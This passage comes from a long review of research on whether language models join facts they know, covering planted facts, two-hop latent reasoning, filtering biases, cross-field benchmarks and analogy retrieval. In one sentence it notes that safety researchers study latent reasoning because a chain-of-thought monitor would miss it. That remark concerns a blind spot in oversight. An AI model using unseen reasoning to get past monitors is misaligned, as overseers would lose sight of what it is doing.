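The first copy still scored 0% after four times as much training on the new capitals, even though it had stored them. When the researchers took the model's internal state from just before the answer in a request that worked and inserted it into one that failed, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%.

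Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons. The most likely explanation is that their models had been trained on many wordings of the facts and had also been trained extensively to answer questions. Neither is true of a planted fact, so a model that completes "K7 stiffens under" may be unable to use the fact when given a maintenance log. Training the model on unrelated facts in several forms beforehand should reduce this risk. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, even training on incorrect capitals in just one other form raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 63.9%.

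True-or-false checks are particularly unreliable for planted facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged the models' ability to produce the invented facts much more than their ability to confirm them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both versions as true.

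### The same reasoning with different facts

Another approach is to keep the reasoning the same and change the facts it needs. In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built 144 pairs of problems from different sciences that are meant to share a solution procedure but no specialist knowledge. In one pair, the model has to find the pressure of a gas using the ideal gas law and the pH of a weak acid using a formula from chemistry. Both problems involve recalling a formula, substituting the values and calculating. If the model solves only one of them, Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the difference to missing knowledge.

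Their main measure concerns improvements rather than failures. They compared a reasoning model with a standard one, or the same model with reasoning on and off, and counted a gain wherever only the reasoning version solved a problem. The measure is the share of pairs with a gain in which just one of the two problems improved:

p_know = (pairs with one gain) / (pairs with one gain + pairs with two gains)

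The researchers argue that if reasoning improved the shared procedure, both problems in a pair should benefit. Across five comparisons, only one problem improved in 63 of the 69 pairs with a gain (91.3%). They conclude that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve and apply knowledge.

This conclusion may be right, and it fits the findings on recall, but the 91.3% hardly supports it. When the researchers switched reasoning on in the same model, it produced few gains and about as many losses. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems out of 288 and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. If such gains fell on problems at random, about 96% of pairs with a gain would have just one at Qwen's rate, and about 99% at Gemini's. Luck alone would produce a p_know at least as high as the one they report.

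Some of the pairs also seem faulty. One printed example asks for a probability about an average, first for oxygen intake and then for the concentration of a salt solution. Both problems need the same statistical theorem, so they don't test different knowledge. The answer key also gives 0.6247 for both, although the correct value for the salt solution is about 0.88. A model that solved both correctly would appear to lack knowledge of chemistry.

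The paired design would still be useful alongside a separate check of each part. An evaluator could ask for the gas law and the pH formula separately, then look only at the pairs for which the model gives both correctly. If the model still solved only one problem in a pair, a missing formula could not explain the failure on the other.

### How filtering changes the result

If the evaluator drops every item that fails this check, the remaining items rely on facts the model recalls easily. The model is probably also most likely to use those facts when a problem calls for them, so the results would overstate how well it connects everything it has stored. Keeping all the items would understate this ability, because missing facts would count as missed connections.

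Suppose an evaluator has 200 items and sorts them by what the model knows. These numbers are invented.

| Knowledge of the two facts | Items | Solved without a hint | Solved with the field named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls both easily | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| Has both stored, but struggles to recall at least one | 60 | 6 (10%) | 36 (60%) |
| Lacks at least one | 40 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| All items | 200 | 56 (28%) | 116 (58%) |

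The model connects 56 of the 160 pairs of facts it has stored, or 35%. The measured rate is 50% with a strict filter and 28% with no filter. The strict filter also lowers the measured hint effect, from 37.5 points on the 160 items to 30, because it removes the items on which a hint helps most.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of error in a related setting, where researchers keep only the questions that a model answered correctly. Applied to the 160 items, it is:

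Filtered rate − unfiltered rate = Cov(success, passing the filter) / P(passing the filter)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much passing and success vary together. Here it is about 0.094, and 100 of the 160 items (0.625) pass. The error is therefore 0.094 / 0.625 = 0.15, which is the 15-point difference between 35% and 50%. If success were unrelated to passing, the covariance would be zero and the filter would introduce no error. The error grows as the filter gets stricter, unless the link between passing and success weakens at the same time.

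Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested a stricter filter on questions that combine the dates of historical events. The usual filter requires the model to answer each part correctly once. The stricter filter also requires consistent correct answers across several phrasings. It removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the usual filter, and the measured rate of failure to combine the facts fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

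Yu and colleagues regard the lower failure rate as a correction, since the model did not reliably know the facts in the cases they removed. But the model may have stored some of those facts and had trouble recalling them, in which case the stricter filter also removed real failures. The drop in the rate doesn't show how many of the removed cases were real failures.

Strict filters can also leave very little data. In the same study, fewer than five cases survived at any level of difficulty for models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B made no errors on the simplest questions, but only 17 cases had passed the filter, so the result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20%. The filter also keeps a different set of cases for each model, so a comparison between two models may partly reflect which cases each one passed. The evaluator can check for this by repeating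 the comparison on the cases that both models passed.

*Omanic* (2026) avoids discarding items by grouping multi-step questions by how many of their parts the model got wrong. Even when the model got every part right, it answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning. A test of connections can use the same layout, with the success rate and number of items for each level of knowledge, and the total for all items underneath. The middle row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because the evaluator has to decide what counts as stored. Publishing each item's recall rate in both directions, and whether the model recognised the fact, lets readers change the threshold and see how much the result depends on it.

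The top row is the relevant figure for whether a model can reason from two facts available to it. If the items resemble the problems users bring, the total is more relevant to how often the model will make such connections for a user, because it also counts failures of recall.

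## Joining facts when the question calls for both

After checking which facts a model knows, an evaluator can ask a *two-hop question*, which takes two of those facts to answer. An example is "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The first hop goes from Tesla to his age at death, 86, and the second goes from 86 to radon, the element with that atomic number. The number 86 is called the bridge, and the question doesn't mention it.

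Models often know both facts and still get such questions wrong. The *compositionality gap* measures how often this happens:

Compositionality gap = P(two-hop answer wrong | both single facts known)

If a model knows both facts for 120 of 200 questions and answers 48 of those 120 correctly, its gap is 60%. The gap excludes questions where the model lacks either fact, so it depends on how strictly the evaluator decides what the model knows.

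*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Models that reason before answering did better. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the same generation.

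Most two-hop tests forbid a chain of thought, because once a model has written "Tesla died at 86", it only has to answer a question about a single fact. Without that step, it has to find and use the bridge within the internal computation that produces the answer, which researchers call *latent* reasoning. Safety researchers study it because anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought would miss it. It probably matters for unprompted connections too. A model that must write the bridge down first needs something to prompt it to do so, but one that can reason latently might connect the facts while working on something else.

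### What the question gives away

A two-hop question indicates which facts to join. For the turbine seals, the question would be "What does the sound from a bat deterrent do to K7?" Answering it requires the same two facts as explaining the failures in the maintenance log, namely that the deterrents emit 40 kHz ultrasound and that K7 stiffens under it. But the question names the deterrent and the polymer and implies that one affects the other, so its writer has already made the connection and the model only has to fill in the frequency.

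These tests therefore measure whether a model can join facts when asked to. A model could score 100% and still never connect a failed seal to bat deterrents, because finding a distant idea that the question does not name is a separate problem. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't join two facts when asked to is unlikely to do so unasked.

The questions are also more clear-cut than scientific problems. Tesla's age at death is exactly radon's atomic number, whereas fish oil changes blood viscosity by an amount that may not be enough to matter to a Raynaud's patient. Every question has an answer, so the tests don't measure how often a system reports a connection that doesn't exist. And the link between Tesla and radon explains nothing about either of them, unlike the link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

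Questions that call for joining two facts are useful because they isolate one step required for every connection, and because an evaluator can write thousands of them with a definite answer key.

### Two invented facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tests whether models join facts or just remember answers from their training data. It uses invented facts to rule out remembered answers. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model learns these facts from separate training examples and then has to say which city Russ's spouse was born in.

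The researchers generated 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, so the models had many examples of joining facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers kept the two-hop questions for those pairs for the test.

All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without a chain of thought, they scored no better than chance. The researchers could also measure the probability that the two open models assigned to the correct city. It was about as probable as a city picked at random from the other test answers, so the models were not narrowly missing the right answer.

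One possible cause is the order in which a model looks up facts. It processes text in a fixed sequence of stages, called *layers*, and has to identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. If it stores the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if this were the only problem, facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, and the models would score around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the higher ones, and the models still failed. They also trained a model to represent "Hay" internally when it read "Russ's spouse". It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

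When both facts always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the new two-hop questions without a chain of thought. It could also do so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with facts about ten other couples. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model that sees Russ and Showing in one document can learn to associate them directly, so the same-document result may not involve much joining.

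Models seem to join facts more easily when people have already linked them by putting them in the same document or prompt. This matters a great deal for connections between fields. Swanson was interested in fish oil and Raynaud's precisely because nobody had written about them together. If an evaluator tests a model on facts that authors often mention together, the result will probably overstate how well the model joins facts from literatures that don't cite each other.

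In the last experiment, Balesni and colleagues combined an invented fact with one the model already knew. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought, across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so if all its correct answers relied on those, it joined about 31% of the pairs it could have joined (0.20 / 0.65). The people in the questions were invented, so no document could have contained the answers. This is good evidence that models can join separately learned facts latently, though not reliably. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why using one real fact made so much difference.

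### Why a known fact may not work as the second step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 symbols, so the researchers knew everything the models had seen. The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop chains, but these used only 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000, called *solitary* facts, appeared only by themselves.

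After long training, a model could join facts from the 95% in combinations it had never seen. It could also start a chain with a solitary fact if the final fact had appeared in other chains. But its accuracy stayed near chance on chains that ended with a solitary fact, even though it had learned all of those facts.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure through the model's eight layers. The model finds the bridge by about the fifth layer, so the upper layers have to look up the next fact from there. But when a model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only turn it into output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look up an isolated fact from a bridge.

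This would also explain why a chain of thought helps so much. Writing the bridge down turns it back into text, which the lower layers can process as usual. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect without text by running the model's computation twice through the same four layers. Accuracy on chains that ended with a solitary fact rose to 97% if the other fact had appeared in chains, and to 84% if both were solitary. With natural-language facts, the scores were between 62% and 79%. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that a looped model did not generalise in this way when the training data had only two or four two-hop sentences per fact. Zhang and colleagues had used about seven, so looping may depend on training text with an unusually large number of chains.

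In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in models trained on English biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The models recalled up to 99% of single facts about people who had never appeared in a sentence combining two facts, but answered at most 2% of two-hop questions about them. For people who had appeared in such sentences, the best result was 78%, on questions left out of the final stage of training. None of the nine training formats they tried extended this ability to the first group. The researchers conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to join facts. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether related facts that only appear near each other in long documents would help in the same way as facts combined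 in one sentence.

A new connection between fields may well end with a fact that no author has used in this way before. If large models share the weakness of these small ones, they will have particular trouble making such connections without writing out the steps.

Models also have trouble combining facts that an evaluator has planted. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on two-hop questions, such as who is the head of state of a person's country. The models answered 51–54% correctly when using facts learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning taught them a new nationality for the person, they could state it but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Many of their wrong answers were the bridge, such as "Japan", instead of a head of state.

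To locate the fault, Shi took a model's internal state from when it read the word "Japan" and inserted it where the question referred to the person's country. Accuracy on one model rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. The models could still take the second step, but fine-tuning had stored the new fact in a form suited to repeating it, not to reasoning from it. A training method that corrects this raised accuracy to 62–71%. The old facts that Shi's new ones replaced may have interfered, so the loss could be smaller for a wholly new fact, such as K7's response to ultrasound.

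A test built on planted facts can therefore underestimate how well a model joins facts it learned in pretraining. Two-hop questions can help check for this. If a model can't work out what the sound from a bat deterrent does to K7, even with a chain of thought, its failure to explain the maintenance log is poor evidence that it didn't look for a connection.

### Removing shortcuts

When a test uses real facts, the main risk is that a model gets the answer without joining them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge between the two facts is the year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. But documents about Johansson often mention the United States, so a model could give the right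 answer without working out the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

To remove the first kind of shortcut, Yang and colleagues started with about 100,000 candidate questions and discarded any whose starting name and answer appeared together in a document. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched a substitute collection of 4.8 billion documents from six public sources. This left 7,232 questions. To deal with guessing, they asked each question again with the name removed, so that the Olympics question mentioned only an unnamed person's year of birth. They excluded a question for any model that still answered it correctly.

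Like Swanson's citation check, the document search cannot rule out that someone made the link elsewhere, but the filtering clearly matters. For 85% of the questions in an earlier set about celebrities, the starting name and answer appeared together in a single public corpus. When Yang and colleagues built a comparable set without their safeguards, models scored about three times as high on average.

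On the filtered questions, GPT-4o joined 7.6% of the pairs of facts it knew without a chain of thought, and 92.8% with one. The 7.6% averages a success rate of 84.5% when the bridge was a country, 5.7% when it was a year, and the results for other bridge types. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 82.6% for countries and 6.7% for years. The overall score almost entirely reflects performance on years, which are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, while countries are the bridge in only 166. A different mix of questions could have produced nearly any score between the year and country results.

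Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because their training data more often presents facts about countries together. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Many texts go from a person or university to a country and then to something about that country, so a model learns to use country facts as a second step, even if no document mentions a particular university together with the answer. Few texts go from someone's year of birth to that year's Nobel laureate. Removing pairs of names that appear together does not remove this advantage.

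It is unclear whether a technical bridge such as blood viscosity behaves more like a country or a year. An evaluator who tests links between fields should report results for each type of bridge separately, since the average may depend more on the choice of questions than on the model.

A correct answer does not prove that the model used the intermediate fact, even when the question has no obvious shortcut. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal states of a small Llama model while it answered questions. When it translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite before the Spanish word appeared. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year, although the method might have missed a director represented in some other form.

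### Newer models and longer chains

Newer models are better than older ones at joining facts without a chain of thought. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions under this condition, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, tested in October. Detkov and colleagues turned reasoning off and used only chains in which the model had answered each single question correctly. The models completed 37–64% of two-hop chains from memory, and at most 12% of chains with four or more hops. These scores aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's because the questions differ. Shortcuts may also account for some successes. Detkov and colleagues removed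 chains with a direct link between non-neighbouring items in the Wikidata database, but this filter is weaker than searching billions of documents.

When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models completed every two-hop chain and at least 94% of three-hop chains. So current models join two facts much more easily when both are in the context. A test that puts two findings in the prompt will tend to overestimate how well the model can combine them from memory.

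Joining facts can still be hard when the facts are supplied. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The same difficulty might affect a scaffold that fills the context with hundreds of findings and relies on the model to spot a chain without writing anything down. Smaller models struggle with far fewer facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people. For three more people it gave no year, only the name of someone in the first group who was the same age. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat guessing.

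Post-training may also matter. Yu and colleagues compared three models that were about equally accurate on single dates. When asked to put two events in order, the models failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the cases where they could recall both dates. The highest rate is close to chance, and each rate is based on at most 25 cases, so the exact differences mean little. Using a chain of thought cut failures by a factor of three to five.

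Two-hop questions are now a fairly easy test for a model that can reason in writing. It is much less certain whether the model would start the right chain of reasoning if the question did not spell it out.

### Problems that span several sciences

Two-hop questions are mostly about celebrities, countries and dates. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests combinations of scientific fields. Its 8,598 sessions, each a series of related questions, cover 20 fields. Each session draws on one to four fields. The benchmark includes 24 combinations of two fields, 10 of three and 8 of four.

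Gong and colleagues measured how similar different fields' questions were and combined fields that were close to each other. They wanted realistic combinations, but as a result the benchmark mostly joins neighbouring fields, which are likely to share vocabulary and authors. A language model then wrote questions that drew on the chosen fields in set proportions. Three other models checked the proportions and the difficulty, and the researchers deleted questions on which the models' answers differed widely. People reviewed the finished sessions.

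A session counts as a success if the model gets a large enough share of its questions right. The table shows the average success rates for six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for two *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

| Models and type of question | One field | Two fields | Three fields | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
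| Large models, definite answers | 38.7% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| Large models, open-ended | 32.1% | 25.1% | 20.8% | 27.9% |
| Mixture-of-experts, definite answers | 82.1% | 48.8% | 50.2% | 42.0% |
| Mixture-of-experts, open-ended | 40.7% | 32.0% | 50.0% | 48.5% |

Gong and colleagues describe a "systematic reasoning collapse" that accelerates as fields are added. The success rates fit this description poorly. For large models on questions with definite answers, nearly all of the drop in success comes when the second field is added. On open-ended questions, the mixture-of-experts models did better with four fields than with one.

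Other measures show a steadier decline. The large models' average recall, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response, fell from 28.8% with one field to 25.8% with two, 22.5% with three and 18.2% with four. A separate evaluation that judged answers by their meaning also found a fall, from 37.1% with one field to 26.8% with four, so wording alone does not explain the decline. But some of the rankings are strange. On single-field questions with definite answers, Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, succeeded in 74.6% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 42.5%, which makes it doubtful that the scores mainly reflect scientific ability.

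In a long session, an early mistake can make later answers wrong. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues compared only the opening questions and found that models already did worse when a session combined fields. However, the combined questions were also harder, and the researchers did not test each model separately on the facts from each field.

Adding parts to a problem lowers the score even if combining them adds no difficulty. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) uses this effect deliberately, merging two to thirteen subproblems from areas such as coding, mathematics and web search into one problem whose answer depends on all of them. The best of the three models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 43.3% of the 30 problems. A model that solved each subproblem 92% of the time would solve a problem with ten independent subproblems about as often, since 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

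The same problem affects other comparisons between single-field and cross-field tasks. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 38.6% on 602 questions from one discipline and 32.0% on 514 questions that spanned several, but the paper cautions that counting disciplines does not isolate difficulty. *NatureBench* (2026) tested whether coding agents could match published scientific results, and nine of the ten agents analysed fell further short on cross-discipline tasks. However, there were only 15 cross-discipline tasks, compared with 75 from single disciplines, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

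A fairer comparison would match each cross-field problem with a single-field problem that has the same number of steps, and would test the model on each fact separately. For the turbine seals, the matching problem might combine two facts from polymer science, such as which ingredient a cleaning fluid contains and how K7 reacts to it. If a model knows all the facts but still does worse when they come from different fields, the distance between the fields is a plausible explanation.

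## Finding a useful idea in another field

A researcher with an unsolved problem has to work out where to start and what to look for, both of which a two-hop question specifies. The idea that would help may belong to a field with its own vocabulary. A single entity may link the idea to the problem, as blood viscosity links fish oil to Raynaud's, but sometimes the two fields share only a pattern of relations.

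Evaluators test this ability in two ways. Some give a system a problem and a list of papers to rank, at least one of which contains a usable idea. The rankings are easy to score, but the list already contains the answer. Others give a language model only the problem and study the ideas it proposes. This is closer to testing for unprompted connections, though it is harder to judge which ideas are right.

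### What makes two problems analogous

Jung and Kim's group built the largest test of this kind. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, define structural analogy formally, following a theory that Gentner published in 1983. They describe a problem as a set of objects O and a set of relations R among those objects. Call the unsolved problem q, and the problem that another paper addressed d. An analogy between them has two parts:

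- an object mapping M, which gives each object in q at most one counterpart in d
- a set S of the relations in q that still hold in d when each object is swapped for its counterpart

In symbols:

S = { r(o₁, …, oₖ) ∈ R_q : r(M(o₁), …, M(oₖ)) ∈ R_d }

M must pair at least two objects, and S must contain at least one relation. A shared property, such as both things being liquid, does not count as a relation because every relation involves two or more objects.

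Their main example is the diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. The 2015 paper that introduced these models had to represent a very complicated distribution, such as which arrangements of pixels look like photographs. Its solution was to convert that distribution into a simple one in many small steps and learn to reverse them. Nonequilibrium statistical physics, the study of systems that are being driven from one state to another, already had mathematics for a similar process. In the notation above:

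M = {data distribution ↦ initial equilibrium state, simple distribution ↦ final equilibrium state}

S = {CONVERTS(data distribution, simple distribution)}

This definition is broad enough that baking also counts as analogous to the diffusion problem, because a bakery converts flour into bread and flour can be the counterpart of the data distribution. Jung and colleagues therefore also require that the papers share no topic and that the other paper's contribution, carried over through the mapping, help solve the problem. The second requirement rules out the bakery, but it is also the hardest to judge. Other pairs in their data share more structure. For example, completing a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, corresponds to finishing a partly coloured graph, with four objects and three relations carried over.

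### A benchmark built from citations

Jung and colleagues looked for cases where an author had already borrowed an idea. They took papers published in high-impact venues between 2010 and 2025 and kept the citations that linked papers on different topics, using about 4,500 topics from OpenAlex, a research catalogue. A language model then read both abstracts and the sentences containing the citation, wrote out M and S, and judged whether the citing paper used, or could use, the cited idea through that analogy. This filter discarded about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the citation only gave background. A second model checked that the remaining papers had actually used the idea.

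For each surviving pair, a model wrote a question beginning "How to" that states the problem without giving the solution or using the other field's terminology. The researchers then added 150 *hard negatives*, papers that look relevant but that a model rated as no help with the problem. Up to 50 of these share a topic with the problem, and another 50 share a topic only with the correct paper, so a system can't succeed just by picking papers that resemble the question or come from the correct paper's field.

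The finished test has 1,300 questions, 50 from each of 26 fields. One of the researchers checked small samples of the model's judgements and agreed with 92–96% of them.

About 80% of the pairs in the whole dataset cross from one of the 26 fields to another, but some pairs are much more closely related than others. In one pair, a paper on the geometry of matrices helps with averaging in turbulent flows. In another, the question is how to get genetic sequence data for cotton flowers without a full genome, and the correct paper describes doing this for tilapia, a fish. The second pair is a weak example of an idea from another field because it applies much the same laboratory method to a different species.

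The test also covers only links that an author has already made, because every correct answer comes from a citation. Swanson was looking for links between literatures that never cite each other, so the test excludes those links.

### Finding and recognising

The main score is Recall@10, the share of questions for which the system ranks the correct paper in its top ten. Ranking the 151 papers at random would give 0.07.

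| System | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| SPECTER2, a retriever trained on scientific citations | 0.09 |
| BM25, which matches words | 0.16 |
| Gemini Embedding and inf-retriever-v1-pro, the best existing retrievers | 0.26 |
| BM25 with passages written by a language model | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B after training on similar pairs | 0.69 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model that reads the candidates | 0.81 |

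Most of the *retrievers* are search programs that turn each paper into a list of numbers without using the question, then look for papers whose numbers are similar to the question's. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Xiaomi model, processes the question and the papers together. It picked the best five papers from each of eight groups, narrowed those 40 to ten, and scored each of the ten separately. It ranked the correct paper first for 58% of the questions, compared with 12% for the best existing retriever.

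This looks like the gap between finding an analogy and recognising one. The students Gentner tested also rated analogous stories as good matches but rarely thought of them unaided. However, the comparison here uses a different system for each task, so a retriever ranking a paper low isn't evidence that MiMo would have failed to think of it. Both systems also rank the same 151 papers, so neither has to recall the idea or search the whole literature for it.

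Training closes most of the gap, which is another reason to doubt this reading. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.17 before Jung and colleagues trained it on 10,573 pairs of problems and borrowed ideas, and 0.69 afterwards. It was still a retriever ranking the same list. Its score rose by at least 0.38 even on broad areas of science left out of its training. The low scores therefore seem to arise largely because existing retrievers learn to judge relevance mostly by similarity of topic.

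The way the test was made may also give the language model an advantage. Other language models chose the correct papers and the hard negatives by rating whether each could help solve the problem, and MiMo was given almost the same question. Some of the 0.81 may reflect agreement between language models about what sounds useful.

The 0.44 in the table is more informative about unprompted connections. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, another language model, only the question, asked for a passage from a scientific paper that would answer it, and added eight such passages to the search query. One question was how to describe the relations between occupational stress and job satisfaction without including unnecessary links. The correct paper is about choosing among Gaussian graphical models, a statistical tool for estimating networks. BM25 ranked the paper 148th of 151 from the question alone, because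 the question and the paper share almost no words. Five of GLM-5.3's eight passages mentioned Gaussian graphical models, and BM25 ranked the paper first when the passages were added.

Nothing in that prompt mentioned statistics or indicated that the answer lay in another field. But psychologists have used these networks for years, so GLM-5.3 may have learned the connection from their papers. The rise from 0.16 to 0.44 also doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 named the right method, since any word in a passage that happens to match can improve a ranking.

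A cleaner comparison would use the same language model for both tasks. In some runs, the evaluator would give the model only the question and ask for methods that might help, counting an answer as correct if it names the method in the right paper. In other runs, the model would get the question and the list of candidates. Any difference in results would come from seeing the candidates.

### Removing the vocabulary

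If different vocabularies hide a match, rewriting the papers in common terms should reveal it. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) tested this on 109 papers from 18 families of methods. One family consists of methods for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, which control engineers call Kalman filtering and geoscientists call data assimilation. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, described what each paper computes without naming its field or any standard method, and labelled features such as the type of data.

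A simple word-matching program then ranked all pairs of papers from different fields. Kulikowski measured *average precision*, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one and about 0.04 for a random order. The program scored 0.222 using the papers' abstracts and 0.557 using Haiku's descriptions and labels. Four retrievers trained on scientific text did worse than word matching when they used the abstracts.

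Most of this improvement probably came from describing the computation rather than from removing the field's vocabulary. In a separate comparison with another model, descriptions that kept the field's words raised average precision from 0.222 to 0.314, and removing those words raised it only a little more, to 0.352. The second increase could be due to chance.

Kulikowski also had a model rewrite ten of the papers in two ways, one changing the field but keeping the computation, and the other changing the computation but keeping the field. Haiku's descriptions stayed closer to the original when the computation was kept (a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.46). This was not true of the abstracts.

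The 109 papers came from families that Kulikowski already knew to match, so this tests whether existing matches can be found. A larger collection of 501 papers gave some evidence about new matches. With all pairs among the original 109 excluded, three language models judged that 8 of the top 30 pairs solved the same problem closely enough to exchange methods, compared with none of 30 random pairs. Not all of these pairs were distant; the top one joined a method for tracking spacecraft with one for estimating orientation.

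In one of four practical checks, about 60 lines of standard code nearly reproduced the output of a specialised program for drug dosing. On data from 20 patients, the code estimated that the body clears the drug at 3.90 litres an hour, compared with the program's 4.00. But Kulikowski had already traced this link through citations and had planted the paper in the collection.

In this system, Haiku describes the papers in a common language, and a scaffold program, rather than Haiku, compares every pair. The results therefore show what a scaffold can find, but they are weak evidence of whether Haiku would mention data assimilation to someone who asked about drug dosing.

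### Choosing an inspiration from a list

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to do the ranking. It draws on 1,386 papers published from 2024 onwards in 12 disciplines. A language model split each paper into its question, background, hypothesis and *inspirations*, the cited works that the hypothesis drew on. Experts checked the results for 62 papers and found no major errors in 92% of them. Given each paper's research question, other models then had to pick its inspirations from 75 candidates.

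OpenAI's GPT-4o found 45.7% of the inspirations when it could select three papers, or 4% of the candidates, and 83.4% when it could select 20%. Model size mattered surprisingly little. A Llama model with 8 billion weights found 37.9% with three selections. The discipline mattered more, as GPT-4o found 75% of the inspirations in energy science but only 35% in physics. These models are old by now, and newer ones would probably do better.

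Liu and colleagues describe this as finding associations that the model has not already learned, because a hypothesis would not be new if its inspiration were known to be related. That may be true of some papers, but many inspirations probably come from the problem's own field. The models also tended to select papers close to the question, which helps when the inspiration is nearby but hurts when it is distant. The candidates from other disciplines were chosen at random, so a distant inspiration would have had few plausible competitors from its own field. The overall score therefore doesn't measure how well the models find ideas in other fields, and *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* is a better test of that.

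### Asking for ideas without a list

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, gave models no candidates to choose from. They collected 266 biomedical papers that had borrowed a solution from an outside field and used the problems from 50 of them. The published descriptions often revealed that field, so a language model rewrote each problem to state only the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then proposed solutions in three settings. Claude also judged the answers. The table shows how many different fields Claude's answers drew on and what share of each model's answers Claude rated as novel.

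| Setting | What the prompts ask for | Fields in 50 answers (Claude) | Novel: Claude | Novel: GPT | Novel: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No field mentioned | A solution | 3.4 | 1.6% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Other field requested | Another relevant field, then a solution from it | 3.9 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 37.9% |
| Analogy first | Objects and relations mapped to another field, then a solution based on the mapping | 10.3 | 50.4% | 58.8% | 68.8% |

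One problem was to predict how populations of T cells, a type of immune cell, recognise their targets. When prompted to use another field, the model chose ecology and proposed a theory of how common different species are. When it had to build an analogy first, it matched T cells to sensors on a computer network and proposed a method for detecting intruders.

The settings correspond roughly to cue levels. When the prompt doesn't request another field, the model gets the problem and almost no hint, although the prompt does ask for each solution's source field and gives computer science and logistics as examples, which suggests that solutions can come from outside biology. Requesting another field is a bare hint, since the model still has to choose the field. The analogy prompt gives no more information about where the answer is, but it tells the model how to look. For Claude, the request for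 another field added 20 points to the novelty rate, and the instructions for building an analogy added another 29.

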